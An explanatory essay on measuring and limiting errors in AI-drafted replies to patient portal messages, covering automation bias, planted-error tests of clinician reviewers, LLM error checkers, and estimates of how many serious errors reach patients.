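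A warning can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested these measures together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. A green light on flawed advice could also make a reviewer less careful.

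This is consistent with the evidence that AI advice helps doctors on average. *AI Consilium (2026)* summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with an AI's help than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. When most of the advice is good, the gains can outweigh the harm in the few cases where it is wrong, but the patients in those cases don't benefit from the better average.

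### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says that time pressure and high workload make it worse. Hospitals introduce AI drafting mainly to relieve these conditions. If a nurse saves time by checking drafts less carefully, she is also more likely to miss errors.

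*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

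Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to build the radiologists' trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. AI drafts in routine use can build trust in the same way over months. Reviewers who rarely see an error become less watchful, which psychologists call vigilance decrement. Biro and colleagues suspect this affected the physicians in their study, because most drafts were sound. If one draft in 500 has a serious error and a nurse reads 40 a day, she will see one about every two and a half working weeks.

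Anchoring is a different problem, in which a person's judgement stays too close to the first answer she sees. Ketoacidosis and a virus can both cause vomiting and stomach pain. Once a draft has suggested a virus, the physician has an explanation that fits much of the message and less reason to look for another. AHRQ calls this difficulty in thinking past the obvious solution "functional fixedness". A reviewer can read every word attentively and still make this mistake, so telling her to concentrate harder may not help.

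Some errors also take too long to check. A reviewer with current knowledge can recognise bad vaccine advice from memory, but she has to open the record to tell whether a draft has overlooked a kidney test from last year. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor (2026)* points out that a link to the source lets a clinician verify a statement, but nothing similar exists for information the AI left out. The only complete check is to read the full record, which defeats the purpose of the tool.

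*CARE (2026)* includes a small experiment that gives an idea of how long checking takes. Three clinicians compared AI-written summaries with the source documents. Without help from the researchers' software, they took about 11 minutes per summary, identified 50.4 percent of the important omissions, and removed or rewrote 47 percent of the false sentences. Another language model decided what counted as an omission, and the clinicians often disagreed with it, so the 50.4 percent is only a rough guide. One clinician found 70 percent of the omissions and another 20 percent. The documents were also longer than most patient messages. But clinicians at Stanford spent about four and a half minutes on a whole reply, so an 11-minute check would take far more time than a draft could save.

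The Biro study can't separate these explanations, and each calls for a different remedy. If reviewers anchor on the draft, a clinic could hide the draft until they have noted how urgent the message is. If they lack time to open the record, the clinic could show recent results beside the draft. If their vigilance fades, it could limit how many drafts they review in one sitting. Further planted-error tests could show whether any of these remedies works for patient messages.

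Several authors conclude that clinicians can't be the main safeguard. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human watchfulness is unreliable and that designers should build tools that support it. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, objects that relying on clinicians shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. *From authoring to editing* argues more narrowly that review of AI-written notes protects patients only if the reviewer is competent and the review happens, and that the published evidence measures neither. The planted-error results partly support these authors. The physicians in the Biro study still corrected about a third of the errors, so review is worth having, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on it alone.

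### Clinicians who know their patients

Doctors who use drafts every day may object that simulations leave out their main advantage, which is that they know their patients. A family doctor who has treated a man for ten years knows without looking it up that he plays down his symptoms, takes his tablets irregularly, and had a brother who died of a clot. The physicians in the Biro study knew nothing about their fictitious patients beyond what the researchers gave them.

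The objection is fair for errors that conflict with a patient's history, because a test with invented patients tends to overstate how often doctors would miss them in messages to their own patients.

The argument that doctors catch more errors when they know the patient is less convincing for the errors that Biro and colleagues used. A physician doesn't have to know a patient to see that vaccine advice is out of date or that a drug's name is misspelt. A doctor who had never met the family should also have been able to recognise the child's textbook signs of ketoacidosis. Familiarity can even make errors harder to catch. If a patient has written five times about harmless aches in her leg, her doctor may be quicker to accept a draft that treats the sixth as harmless too.

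The advantage of knowing the patient also disappears when someone else covers the inbox. A hospital can find out how often that happens by checking what share of replies come from a clinician who has seen the patient in the past year. It can then test reviewers separately on patients they have treated and patients they haven't, by building some test cases from the histories of their own patients with identifying details changed.

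### Choosing and checking the errors

A hospital that wants to measure its own miss rate would do best to plant errors like those found in its past drafts. If it hasn't logged any, it can start from a published list such as the one in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages (2025)*. The set should include false statements, omissions and misjudged urgency. Some errors should be detectable from the message alone, and others only by checking the patient's record. Each draft should contain just one planted error, or the scorers won't know which one the reviewer noticed.

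Clinicians who won't take part in the test should first confirm that each error matters. In *When Rubrics Fail (2026)*, researchers inserted errors into answers to medical questions, and two people from a group of mostly doctors and medical students judged each of 117 examples. In about 80 percent of these judgments, the error was thought likely to change the diagnosis or treatment. The two judges agreed on 81 examples, and were less likely to agree about needless urgency or overconfident wording than about a wrong dose. If the clinicians checking an error can't agree that it is serious, a hospital shouldn't count it against a reviewer who leaves it in.

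Omissions need an extra check to confirm that the deleted information is really gone. Fox and colleagues deleted facts from clinical notes to test whether other language models would notice. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A message to a patient can also repeat information. If a hospital deletes the sentence telling a woman to have her swollen calf examined today, but the last paragraph still tells her to go to the emergency department if her leg swells, the draft still contains most of the advice.

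Every flawed draft should have a sound version that is identical apart from the error. The hospital then randomly assigns each reviewer one of the two versions. Edits to the sound version show how often reviewers make unnecessary changes or introduce errors. A third group should get the same patient message with no draft. If 60 percent of reviewers miss the clot with the flawed draft and 40 percent miss it without a draft, the draft accounts for 20 percentage points of the miss rate.

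### How often errors should appear

Rare errors make a test more realistic but much longer. To observe reviewers facing an error 88 times, a hospital needs 396 draft reviews if four drafts in 18 are flawed, as in the Biro study, and 1,760 if one in 20 is flawed. At a minute a draft, clinicians would spend about seven hours on the first test and 29 on the second.

A reasonable compromise is to start with a run of sound drafts, as Dratsch and colleagues did with their mammograms, and then place errors at irregular intervals. Reviewers should know that they are in a test of drafting and that drafts can contain mistakes, as they can at work, but not how many to expect. With enough staff, the hospital could give one group frequent errors and another rare ones. If the second group misses more, a short test underestimates the miss rate at work.

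The conditions should otherwise resemble an ordinary working day, with the usual screen, access to a full (fictitious) record and the nurses who normally handle the inbox. Testing reviewers in a quiet room with unlimited time would overstate how many errors they normally catch.

### Scoring a correction

The team should write down what counts as a correction for each error before anyone takes the test. Two people can then score the messages independently, without knowing who sent them. Here is how the rule might work for the woman with the swollen calf:

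| What the reviewer does | Score |
|---|---|
| Sends the draft as it is | Missed, unedited |
| Shortens the advice about ice and sends it | Missed, edited |
| Adds "Do mention your calf at your next appointment" | Noticed, but still unsafe |
| Adds "We need to examine your calf today" | Corrected |
| Discards the draft and writes a reply telling her to come in today | Corrected, draft discarded |
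| Sends nothing and asks a colleague to phone her immediately | Corrected by another route |

The third row should count as a miss, because the patient would still be in danger. It needs its own label, though, since a reviewer who saw the problem but underestimated it needs different help from one who never saw it. The last row shows why scorers can't rely on the message text alone. A nurse who makes a phone call has done the right thing, but scorers wouldn't see that by comparing drafts with sent messages.

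Reviewers could also give each draft an editing-effort rating. The hospital would then have ratings for drafts in which someone else had already established the error, which the Boston study did not have. If reviewers tick "none" for 40 of 88 flawed drafts, the rating has missed 45 percent of them.

### How many reviewers the test needs

The number depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a miss rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, the usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval is:

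n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

With an expected miss rate of 65 percent and a margin of error of 10 points, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.01, or about 88. A margin of 5 points would raise it to about 350.

The 88 observations must be independent, such as from 88 reviewers who each face one error. If 22 reviewers face four errors each, one careless reviewer may account for four of the misses. The required number of observations then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where *m* is the number of errors per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. If *r* is 0.2, which is only a guess, the factor is 1.6, and the hospital would need 141 observations, or 36 reviewers with four errors each. By the same calculation, the 80 observations in the Biro study are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and its overall miss rate has a margin of error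 of about 13 percentage points.

If a test repeats the same few errors, the result may depend on which ones the team chose. Twenty different errors, each seen by a handful of reviewers, give a better estimate of how often reviewers miss errors in general than four errors seen by everyone. A hospital that wants separate miss rates for omissions and false statements needs a full set of test errors for each.

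Comparing two ways of working takes even more people. A hospital needs about 170 independent trials in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 65 to 50 percent. A small clinic can't do this alone, but several clinics that use the same drafting tool could share one set of test messages.

### Keeping planted errors away from patients

Nobody should plant an error in a draft for a real patient, even if a supervisor plans to intercept the message before it goes out, because the supervisor could also fail to stop it. The hospital should run the test in a training copy of its records system, with fictitious patients and no connection to the live portal. Before the test starts, someone should send a harmless message from the training copy and confirm that it doesn't arrive anywhere.

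Each test message should carry a hidden label so that staff can find and delete any misplaced copies. The hospital should also exclude the flawed drafts from any past replies it uses to improve its model, or the model may learn the errors.

A physician who accepted the outdated vaccine advice during the test may also repeat it to a patient the next morning. The organisers should therefore show every reviewer the full list of planted errors, with corrections, before reviewers return to the inbox. They should also promise before the test not to use individual results for discipline. A nurse who fears for her job will check test drafts more carefully than she could on a normal shift, and the hospital will underestimate how often reviewers miss errors.

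## Errors in the drafts clinicians use, and checking by machine

A planted-error test measures how often reviewers miss deliberately inserted mistakes, but not how many mistakes real drafts contain or whether clinicians protect patients by leaving the worst drafts unused. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* has data on the last two from Stanford Health Care. Its main tool is a checker, a language model that flags errors in another model's drafts.

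The Stanford team collected portal messages from October 2024 to January 2025 and kept 146,681 cases that included the patient's message, the draft and the clinician's reply. It used 1,000 cases to write a list of errors and ran the checker on another 1,570. A physician then reviewed 100 of those 1,570 by hand.

### The list of 59 errors

Physicians and researchers began with 37 types of error that they had seen or could think of. OpenAI's o3-mini model then labelled the errors in each draft across the 1,000 cases and proposed 13 new types for errors that didn't fit the list. A physician merged the duplicates, split the types that were too broad, and tried the list on another 100 messages. The final list has 59 types in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigma, and accessibility.

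The draft that didn't mention the swollen calf would count as "missed escalation of care". A draft with no instructions for what to do if the patient gets worse has "missed safety net instructions". Other types of error include the wrong name in the greeting and information from another patient's chart. If a hospital sees one type becoming more common, it knows what to fix, which it could not learn from edit distance.

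The study doesn't report how dangerous each error was, so a wrong name and a missed blood clot each count as one error. The researchers also warn that 1,000 messages contained few or no examples of some rare but clinically important errors.

### How the checker works

For the woman whose new blood pressure tablets make her dizzy, the checker receives her message, the draft, and information from her record, such as her last clinic note and earlier messages in the conversation. It decides whether the draft has any error and explains why. If it finds one, it receives the definitions of all the error types in a second step and picks those that apply.

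In the improved version, the checker also receives up to five similar past messages, with the replies clinicians sent. The software searches for messages to the same physician, department and specialty, and ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the new one. For the dizzy patient, it might find a reply in which her doctor asked another patient for home blood pressure readings. A physician examined the search results for 56 messages and found them helpful in about 86 percent of cases.

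A checker can learn from past replies how a clinic works, but it can also learn the clinic's bad habits. The three clinicians in the Dartmouth study all left out advice about worsening symptoms for nearly half of the messages. A checker that learned from replies like theirs might accept a draft without such advice, though the Stanford team didn't test for this.

The checker also had much the same information as the drafting model, so it too could overlook something recorded only in an older note.

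### The checker against a physician

For the 100 messages reviewed by hand, the physician had access to all the available record and labelled every error on the list:

| | Checker without past messages | Checker with past messages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the physician's errors it found | 30 of 102 (29%) | 59 of 102 (58%) |
| Share of its flags that matched the physician's | 30 of 132 (23%) | 59 of 134 (44%) |
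| Drafts in which it found an error | 43 | 36 |

The version that used past messages clearly did better, but it still missed 43 errors and raised 75 flags that the physician didn't agree with. The physician found errors in 57 drafts and this version flagged only 36, so it must have passed at least 21 drafts in which the physician had found errors.

The Stanford study also gives the checker's accuracy as 96.7 percent, which is misleading. The figure covers every combination of a draft and an error type, and almost all of those combinations had no error. A checker that never flagged anything would have scored 97.2 percent.

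The physician's figure of 57 percent can't be generalized to all of Stanford's drafts, because the team chose the 100 messages so that half had been flagged by the checker. The improved version of the checker flagged only 307 of the full 1,570 drafts (20 percent). The true error rate for all the drafts is probably above 20 percent, given how many errors the checker missed, but the study doesn't establish it.

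These results all assume that one physician's judgments are correct. Clinicians often disagree about drafts, so a second physician might have agreed with some of the checker's 75 unmatched flags.

The physician found errors of clinical reasoning in more drafts than the checker did (54 against 36), but the checker found communication problems in more drafts (32 against 16). The checker was especially poor at detecting when a draft broke the clinic's own procedures, some of which were unwritten.

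### Used and discarded drafts

Clinicians had used 132 of the 1,570 drafts and discarded the other 1,438. The checker found 36 errors in the used drafts (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the discarded ones (0.69 per draft).

That gap is probably too large to be luck. The checker found more than three errors, on average, in each draft it flagged. If the used drafts followed the same pattern, their 36 errors were in about 11 flagged drafts, whereas a random choice of 132 drafts would have included about 26. Some of the gap may arise because simple questions get better drafts and clinicians are more willing to use a draft when the question is simple. But clinicians also seem to have rejected many drafts with visible faults. Among used drafts, failure to answer the whole question was 8 percentage points less common, lack of empathy was 4 points less common, and the wrong patient's data and the wrong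 name were each just over 2 points less common.

A hospital that estimates its error rate from all the drafts its model writes may overestimate the rate in the drafts clinicians use. At Stanford, all 1,570 drafts averaged 0.65 errors each, more than twice the rate among the drafts clinicians used.

Four types of error were slightly more common among used drafts: missed escalation (by 1.1 percentage points), incorrect guidance (0.9), missing advice about what to do if things got worse (0.4), and failure to mention another possible diagnosis (0.3). The researchers had expected clinicians to reject obviously flawed drafts but miss subtler clinical errors, and they say the results confirmed this.

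The excess in missed escalations amounts to one or two messages, since 1.1 percent of 132 drafts is 1.45. The checker that found them was also wrong about more than half of its flags in the comparison with the physician. The excess would be alarming if it were real, because missed escalations are the errors most likely to hurt someone.

Missed escalation may not be more common in used drafts at all, because the study doesn't make clear whether these percentages are shares of drafts or of errors. Elsewhere it gives a frequency of 28 percent for one type of error, which can't be a share of all drafts because that version of the checker flagged only 22 percent of them. If the comparison of used and discarded drafts also gives shares of errors, missed escalation might be one of the 36 errors in used drafts (2.8 percent) and about 17 of the 989 in discarded drafts (1.7 percent), a difference of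 1.1 points. With those counts, missed escalation would be rarer among used drafts (0.8 percent of them) than among discarded ones (1.2 percent).

Clinicians may also have edited the drafts they used before sending them. The checker read the drafts, not the messages patients received, so a clinician who started from a draft with a missed escalation may have added the missing advice. The team could find out by running the checker on the 132 final replies. For now, the comparison is decent evidence that clinicians avoid many obviously bad drafts, but almost no evidence either way about the subtle errors.

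### Counting errors by the sentence

Some studies of other clinical texts report much lower error rates, partly because they count errors per sentence. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had a language model write visit notes from the transcripts of 25 primary care consultations. They tried 18 combinations of prompt and workflow, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript on a review platform called CREOLA, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

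| | Sentences with the error | Could change diagnosis or treatment | Such errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (not supported by the transcript) | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 84 | 0.19 |
| Omission (relevant but missing from the note) | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) | 286 | 0.64 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared. The last column, calculated from the published totals, is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a note. Even with an error rate of only 1.47 percent, there was about one major hallucination for every five notes. Major omissions were more than three times as common.

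These averages don't describe any one system, because the number of errors depended heavily on the prompt. With one prompt, 25 notes contained a total of one major hallucination and ten major omissions. When the model had to extract a list of facts before writing, the notes for the same consultations contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions.

Commercial products still make such errors. Fox and colleagues cite their own 2026 audit of three AI scribes, in which 31.3 percent of 565 notes had at least one verified failure. Two of the three products described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations.

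None of these rates can be applied to replies. A doctor can check a note line by line against the transcript of the conversation it records, but a reply has to give new advice. If a reply failed to tell the woman with the swollen calf to come in today, comparing it with a transcript would not reveal the omission, because no transcript contains that advice. A note's reader is also usually a clinician, who may question it, whereas a patient may simply do what a reply says.

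### Newer models

None of the studies cited here measures how often a model released in 2026 makes serious errors in drafts for a clinician's inbox. Cao and colleagues come closest. They used messages that patients sent between November 2025 and March 2026, but the two models they compared with Epic's tool were from 2025. Clinicians mentioned errors only in optional comments, so the study has no error rate. One comment was about a draft that wrongly told a patient to fast before a prostate blood test.

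In that study, the hospital's own systems beat Epic's by a wide margin on completeness, empathy and editing effort, but by less on correctness. A hospital that switched systems because of the editing ratings might therefore improve the safety of its drafts by less than it expected.

Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, tested newer models on harder cases. They gave GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five deliberately difficult clinical cases and scored the answers against 184 criteria. The models met 80 to 90 percent of the least important criteria but only 32 to 42 percent of the critical ones. Five hard cases are weak evidence about how models handle refill requests. But the models often got minor points right and missed critical ones, and an editing-effort scale handles such answers badly.

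The largest set of real exchanges from 2026 comes from an assistant that answers surgical patients at Mayo Clinic directly. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), physicians classified 1,285 of its answers and judged 357 (28 percent) incorrect. These include responses to questions the assistant lacked the information to answer, needless advice to seek emergency care, and replies to questions it should have declined, so 28 percent is not a rate of dangerous errors. The assistant also ran on a 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

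### What a checker needs to see

Collaco and colleagues tested a checker on the same answers. It caught 322 of the 357 incorrect ones (90 percent) and wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 correct ones (5 percent). This is far better than Stanford's results, but the task was easier. The checker only had to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and the prompt included the hospital's approved guidance. Nearly all the questions were also about surgical care, while questions in a general inbox could be about any medical or administrative topic.

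Incorrect answers were also common in the study, which raised the share of the checker's flags that were right. If 40 of 1,000 drafts had an error, the same checker would catch 36 of them and raise about 52 false alarms. Only 41 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 87 percent in the study.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) shows that a checker's accuracy depends heavily on the information it gets. The study used AI agents that look up results and place orders in a test copy of a records system. Ghafouri took runs in which the agents had done the task correctly and inserted one error into each, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test. Six models then checked the runs. When they were given only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56 percent of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. When they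 were also given the agent's actions and the data from the record, they flagged about 7 percent of the correct runs and most of the faulty ones.

A checker that sees only the patient's message and the draft is in a similar position to those blind checkers. Hospitals should probably still leave out the drafting model's explanation of its reasoning, because in Ghafouri's tests, adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall and made the checkers worse at noticing misreported values.

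Ghafouri got the best results by combining language models with a rule-based program that had the full record. Together they caught 97 percent of the inserted errors. A similar program for messages could compare every drug and dose in a draft with the patient's medication list. It would catch the "daily" methotrexate whenever the list was right.

Rules like that can't find an omission, and language models are poor at it too. Fox and colleagues tested eight checkers on pairs of visit notes that differed by a single error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at picking out the note with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the flawed note had a fact removed. Rewording the question didn't solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive version of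 this method still found only 37 percent of the notes with an omission, while flagging 6 percent of the sound ones.

A checker for replies could work from a list of what the patient wrote, since it has no transcript. For the knee patient, the list would include a swollen, tender calf two weeks after surgery, and the checker would find that the draft mentions neither the swelling nor the pain. This method might catch many omissions, but it would miss the absent question about pregnancy in the Dartmouth example, because the patient with nausea hadn't mentioned pregnancy. None of the studies cited here has tried the method on replies.

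One checker produces a rating much like an editing-effort rating. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, trained models to sort medical texts into four levels, from "expert review not required" to "expert rewrite required". Twelve physicians graded 840 texts for comparison. The trained models had an average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of 83 percent for separating safe texts from unsafe ones but only 51 percent for choosing the exact level. The levels are defined by risk instead of effort, which avoids one fault of the clinicians' scale. But the grade depends on whether a text is consistent with the material the model was given, and a draft can be consistent with the patient's message and still lack the advice she needs.

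### Checkers in working clinics

None of the trials cited here put a checker between a drafting model and the clinician who reviews its messages. Two studies in Africa tested a related setup, in which a language model commented on a health worker's plans for a patient.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and more than 9,000 patients in Kenya. The software runs in the background during a visit and gives green, yellow or red ratings (described in an earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, 2025). In the trial, clinicians with the software wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the software and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians,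 the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the software, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit to patients.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases, so a good alert evidently doesn't guarantee a good correction.

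Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found a different problem at two clinics in Nigeria, where health workers could revise their care plans after receiving a language model's comments. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to a physician's. Academic physicians who later read the paperwork preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

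That last result suggests that when a checker is tested on patient messages, people who judge the corrected drafts from the record alone may overestimate how much the checker improved them. At least some of the judges should be clinicians who know the patients.

### How a checker changes human review

The best argument for an automated checker is that it misses different errors than a tired nurse does. It checks the fortieth draft of the day the same way as the first, and it can compare a dose with the medication list in seconds. Even a checker that misses many errors is useful if it catches some that the reviewer would have sent to patients.

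Checking by machine also produces false alarms. At the rate in the Stanford study, a nurse who reads 40 drafts a day would see about eight flagged drafts, with 26 flags in total. If 44 percent of the flags were right, as in the hand-reviewed sample, about 15 a day would be wrong, and she would have good reason to start dismissing flags.

The opposite danger is that she trusts the checker and only skims the drafts it hasn't flagged. Here is an invented example with 100 false statements and 100 omissions, where the checker catches 80 of the false statements and 30 of the omissions. It assumes that the reviewer corrects everything the checker flags, which is generous given the results from Kenya:

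| | False statements sent to patients | Omissions sent to patients |
|---|---|---|
| No checker; reviewer misses 60% of errors | 60 | 60 |
| Checker added; reviewer as careful as before | 12 | 42 |
| Checker added; reviewer misses 90% of unflagged errors | 18 | 63 |

Even with a careless reviewer, the checker greatly reduces the number of false statements that reach patients, but more omissions get through than without it. The total number of errors falls from 120 to 81, so a hospital that tracked only the total would not notice the increase in omissions.

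One way to limit this effect is to run the checker after the reviewer presses "send" and interrupt her only if the edited reply still seems to contain an error. She would then have no approval from the checker to rely on while reading. But she might still come to rely on the checker to catch errors, and a false alarm would be more annoying after she has pressed "send".

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of machine checkers, suggests a trial period in "silent mode", during which the checker runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. It also warns that a checker that works in one hospital may do worse in another. A silent trial would give a hospital its own figures for missed errors and false alarms, but it can't show whether the checker makes reviewers less careful, because they never see its flags. To test that, the hospital needs to plant errors in drafts, including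 some the checker is known to miss, and give the checker to only half of the reviewers.

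## Deciding when drafts may be used and when to stop

A hospital that has tested its drafts and its reviewers still has to decide whether to switch the tool on. The decision depends largely on how many serious errors will reach patients:

serious errors sent = drafts × share used × serious-error rate among used drafts × miss rate

Suppose a model writes 100,000 drafts a year, clinicians use 12 percent of them, 2 percent of the used drafts have a serious error, and reviewers miss 65 percent of those errors. Clinicians would then start from 12,000 drafts, of which 240 have a serious error, and would send 156 messages a year, or three a week, with the error still in them.

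No single study supplies all four numbers. The 12 percent comes from the pilot Hu and colleagues describe, which included 119 clinicians and assistants. The 65 percent is the lowest miss rate for any of the four errors in the Biro study. The 2 percent is invented, because none of the studies cited here measured how often the drafts clinicians use contain a serious error.

The result changes a lot with the inputs. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone:

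| Input changed | Low value | Errors sent | High value | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share used | 3.4% | 44 | 35.8% | 465 |
| Serious-error rate | 0.2% | 16 | 4% | 312 |
| Miss rate | 52% | 125 | 78% | 187 |

The shares of drafts used come from *Poetic or Prosaic?* and from the Wisconsin pilot after nurses joined it. The miss rates reflect the Biro study's margin of error, and the error rates are guesses. The estimated number of errors reaching patients ranges from four a year with all three low values to about 1,100 with all three high values. The formula is therefore a poor forecast, but it helps a hospital decide what to measure first. The hospital can read the share used from the log, but the serious-error rate could be off by a factor of 20 and takes clinicians' time to measure.

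Each rate must also match the number it is multiplied by. The Dutch hospital's use rate of 58 percent is a share of replies, so multiplying it by the number of drafts would overstate the result. The miss rate should leave out reviewers who discarded the draft, because the use rate already excludes discards and counting them again would make the result too low. If 100 reviewers see a flawed draft, and 20 discard it, 28 correct it and 52 send the error, the miss rate is 52 of 80, or 65 percent.

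The 156 errors should be compared with the number clinicians would make without drafts. In the example, 1.3 percent of the messages that began as drafts contain a serious error. If clinicians writing from scratch made serious errors in 1 percent of replies, they would have sent 120, and drafting adds 36. If they made them in 2 percent, they would have sent 240, and drafting prevents 84. The Indian ophthalmologists' results suggest that drafting could prevent errors, so a hospital should measure its clinicians' unaided replies as well.

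### Before launch

The hospital first has the tool draft replies to a random sample of its own past patient messages. Clinicians rate each draft for editing effort and, separately, for harm. Other clinicians then check the same drafts against the patient's record without seeing the ratings. If most drafts need major editing, the hospital has little reason to launch the tool. If few do, the hospital bases its decision on the independent check.

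Suppose that check finds no serious error in 300 drafts. The true rate could still be about 1 percent. If the rate is *p*, the chance that 300 random drafts are all free of serious errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. For other sample sizes, the "rule of three" gives a quick answer:

upper limit of the error rate (95 percent confidence) ≈ 3 / number of drafts checked

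In the example, a limit of 1 percent would allow 78 serious errors a year to reach patients, while a limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow about eight. To get the limit down to 1 in 1,000, the hospital must check about 3,000 drafts and find no serious errors.

If the checkers find one error, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and if they find two, it becomes 6.3. One error in 300 drafts is therefore consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.6 percent. The rule also assumes that the checkers catch every serious error. If they catch only three-quarters of them, finding none in 300 drafts gives no more assurance than a perfect check of 225, and the upper limit rises to 1.3 percent.

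Checking drafts takes a lot of time. Clinicians in the CARE experiment took 11 minutes per summary. At that rate, checking 300 drafts would take 55 hours, and checking 3,000 would take 550. A small clinic could check 300 before a cautious launch and continue the count afterwards.

In *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) describe a program at Johns Hopkins University for doing this testing outside the live records system. They loaded 6,941 requests for medical advice from 497 patients' accounts. Software masked names, dates and other identifiers, and GPT-4.1 then sorted the messages, flagged urgent ones and drafted replies. Testers can rebuild a past conversation and view it with and without the AI's suggestions. The program also keeps each version of a prompt, so a team can repeat a test exactly.

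Processing a message took about five seconds and cost at most about 4.4 cents. Generating drafts for a sample of 3,000 messages would cost around $130, so almost all the expense of a safety check is the clinicians' time.

The Johns Hopkins tutorial reports that the program works but gives no results on accuracy or safety. It does describe several problems. The masking software missed four identifiers in a test set of 110 items, so the team kept treating every message as confidential. The software also sometimes masked drug names, without which nobody can check a dose. Clinicians who tried the program wanted more information about each patient. Some drafts were long and generic and didn't address the patient's question.

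The next step could be a "shadow deployment", in which the model drafts replies to incoming messages but clinicians don't see the drafts. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, suggested this as one way to test generative AI devices, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Because clinicians still write their own replies to patients, the checkers can look for serious errors in both the hidden drafts and the real replies, which gives the hospital its baseline. A shadow deployment can't show how reviewers will treat the drafts, so the hospital also needs a planted-error test before launch.

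### Which messages should get no draft

Stanford's pilot excluded messages by language, attachment and sender, which have little to do with danger. A hospital can also withhold drafts for urgent and high-risk messages, and it could use software to check each message for signs of urgency. But if it used the Medicaid screen described earlier and withheld a draft at every alert, only about a quarter of messages would get drafts, and the screen would still miss some hazards.

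Rules based on the patient's record are cruder but easier to check. For example, the hospital could withhold drafts for anyone who has had surgery in the past 30 days, is pregnant, or takes a drug on a short list that includes warfarin, methotrexate and insulin. These rules would have prevented drafts for the warfarin, methotrexate and swollen calf messages. A rule based on the topic might have allowed a draft for the calf message, because the woman asked about exercise.

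If the messages excluded from drafting are a fifth of the total but account for half of the serious errors, the number of serious errors sent in the example drops from 156 to 78. But clinicians may answer messages with drafts first because they are quicker to answer, and a patient with chest pain would then wait longer than before. Messages that look urgent should go straight to a nurse.

### Auditing what clinicians send

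Once the tool is in use, the hospital should regularly check a random sample of messages sent unedited, because errors in these messages don't show up in edit logs.

Physicians in the Wisconsin pilot made little or no change to about 15 percent of the drafts they used. At that rate, the hospital in the example would send about 150 lightly edited or unedited drafts a month. If auditors check 100 of them and find no serious errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 percent for the serious-error rate. After a year of monthly audits with no serious errors, the limit falls to 0.25 percent, provided the model and prompt haven't changed.

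The auditors should also compare some edited messages with their drafts, because physicians in the Biro study often edited a draft and left the error in. If 1,000 used drafts contain 20 serious errors and 13 remain in the messages sent, the hospital can calculate an error rate of 2 percent and a miss rate of 65 percent from its own patients' messages. The miss rate would be very imprecise because it is based on only 20 errors, so a planted-error test is still a more efficient way to measure it.

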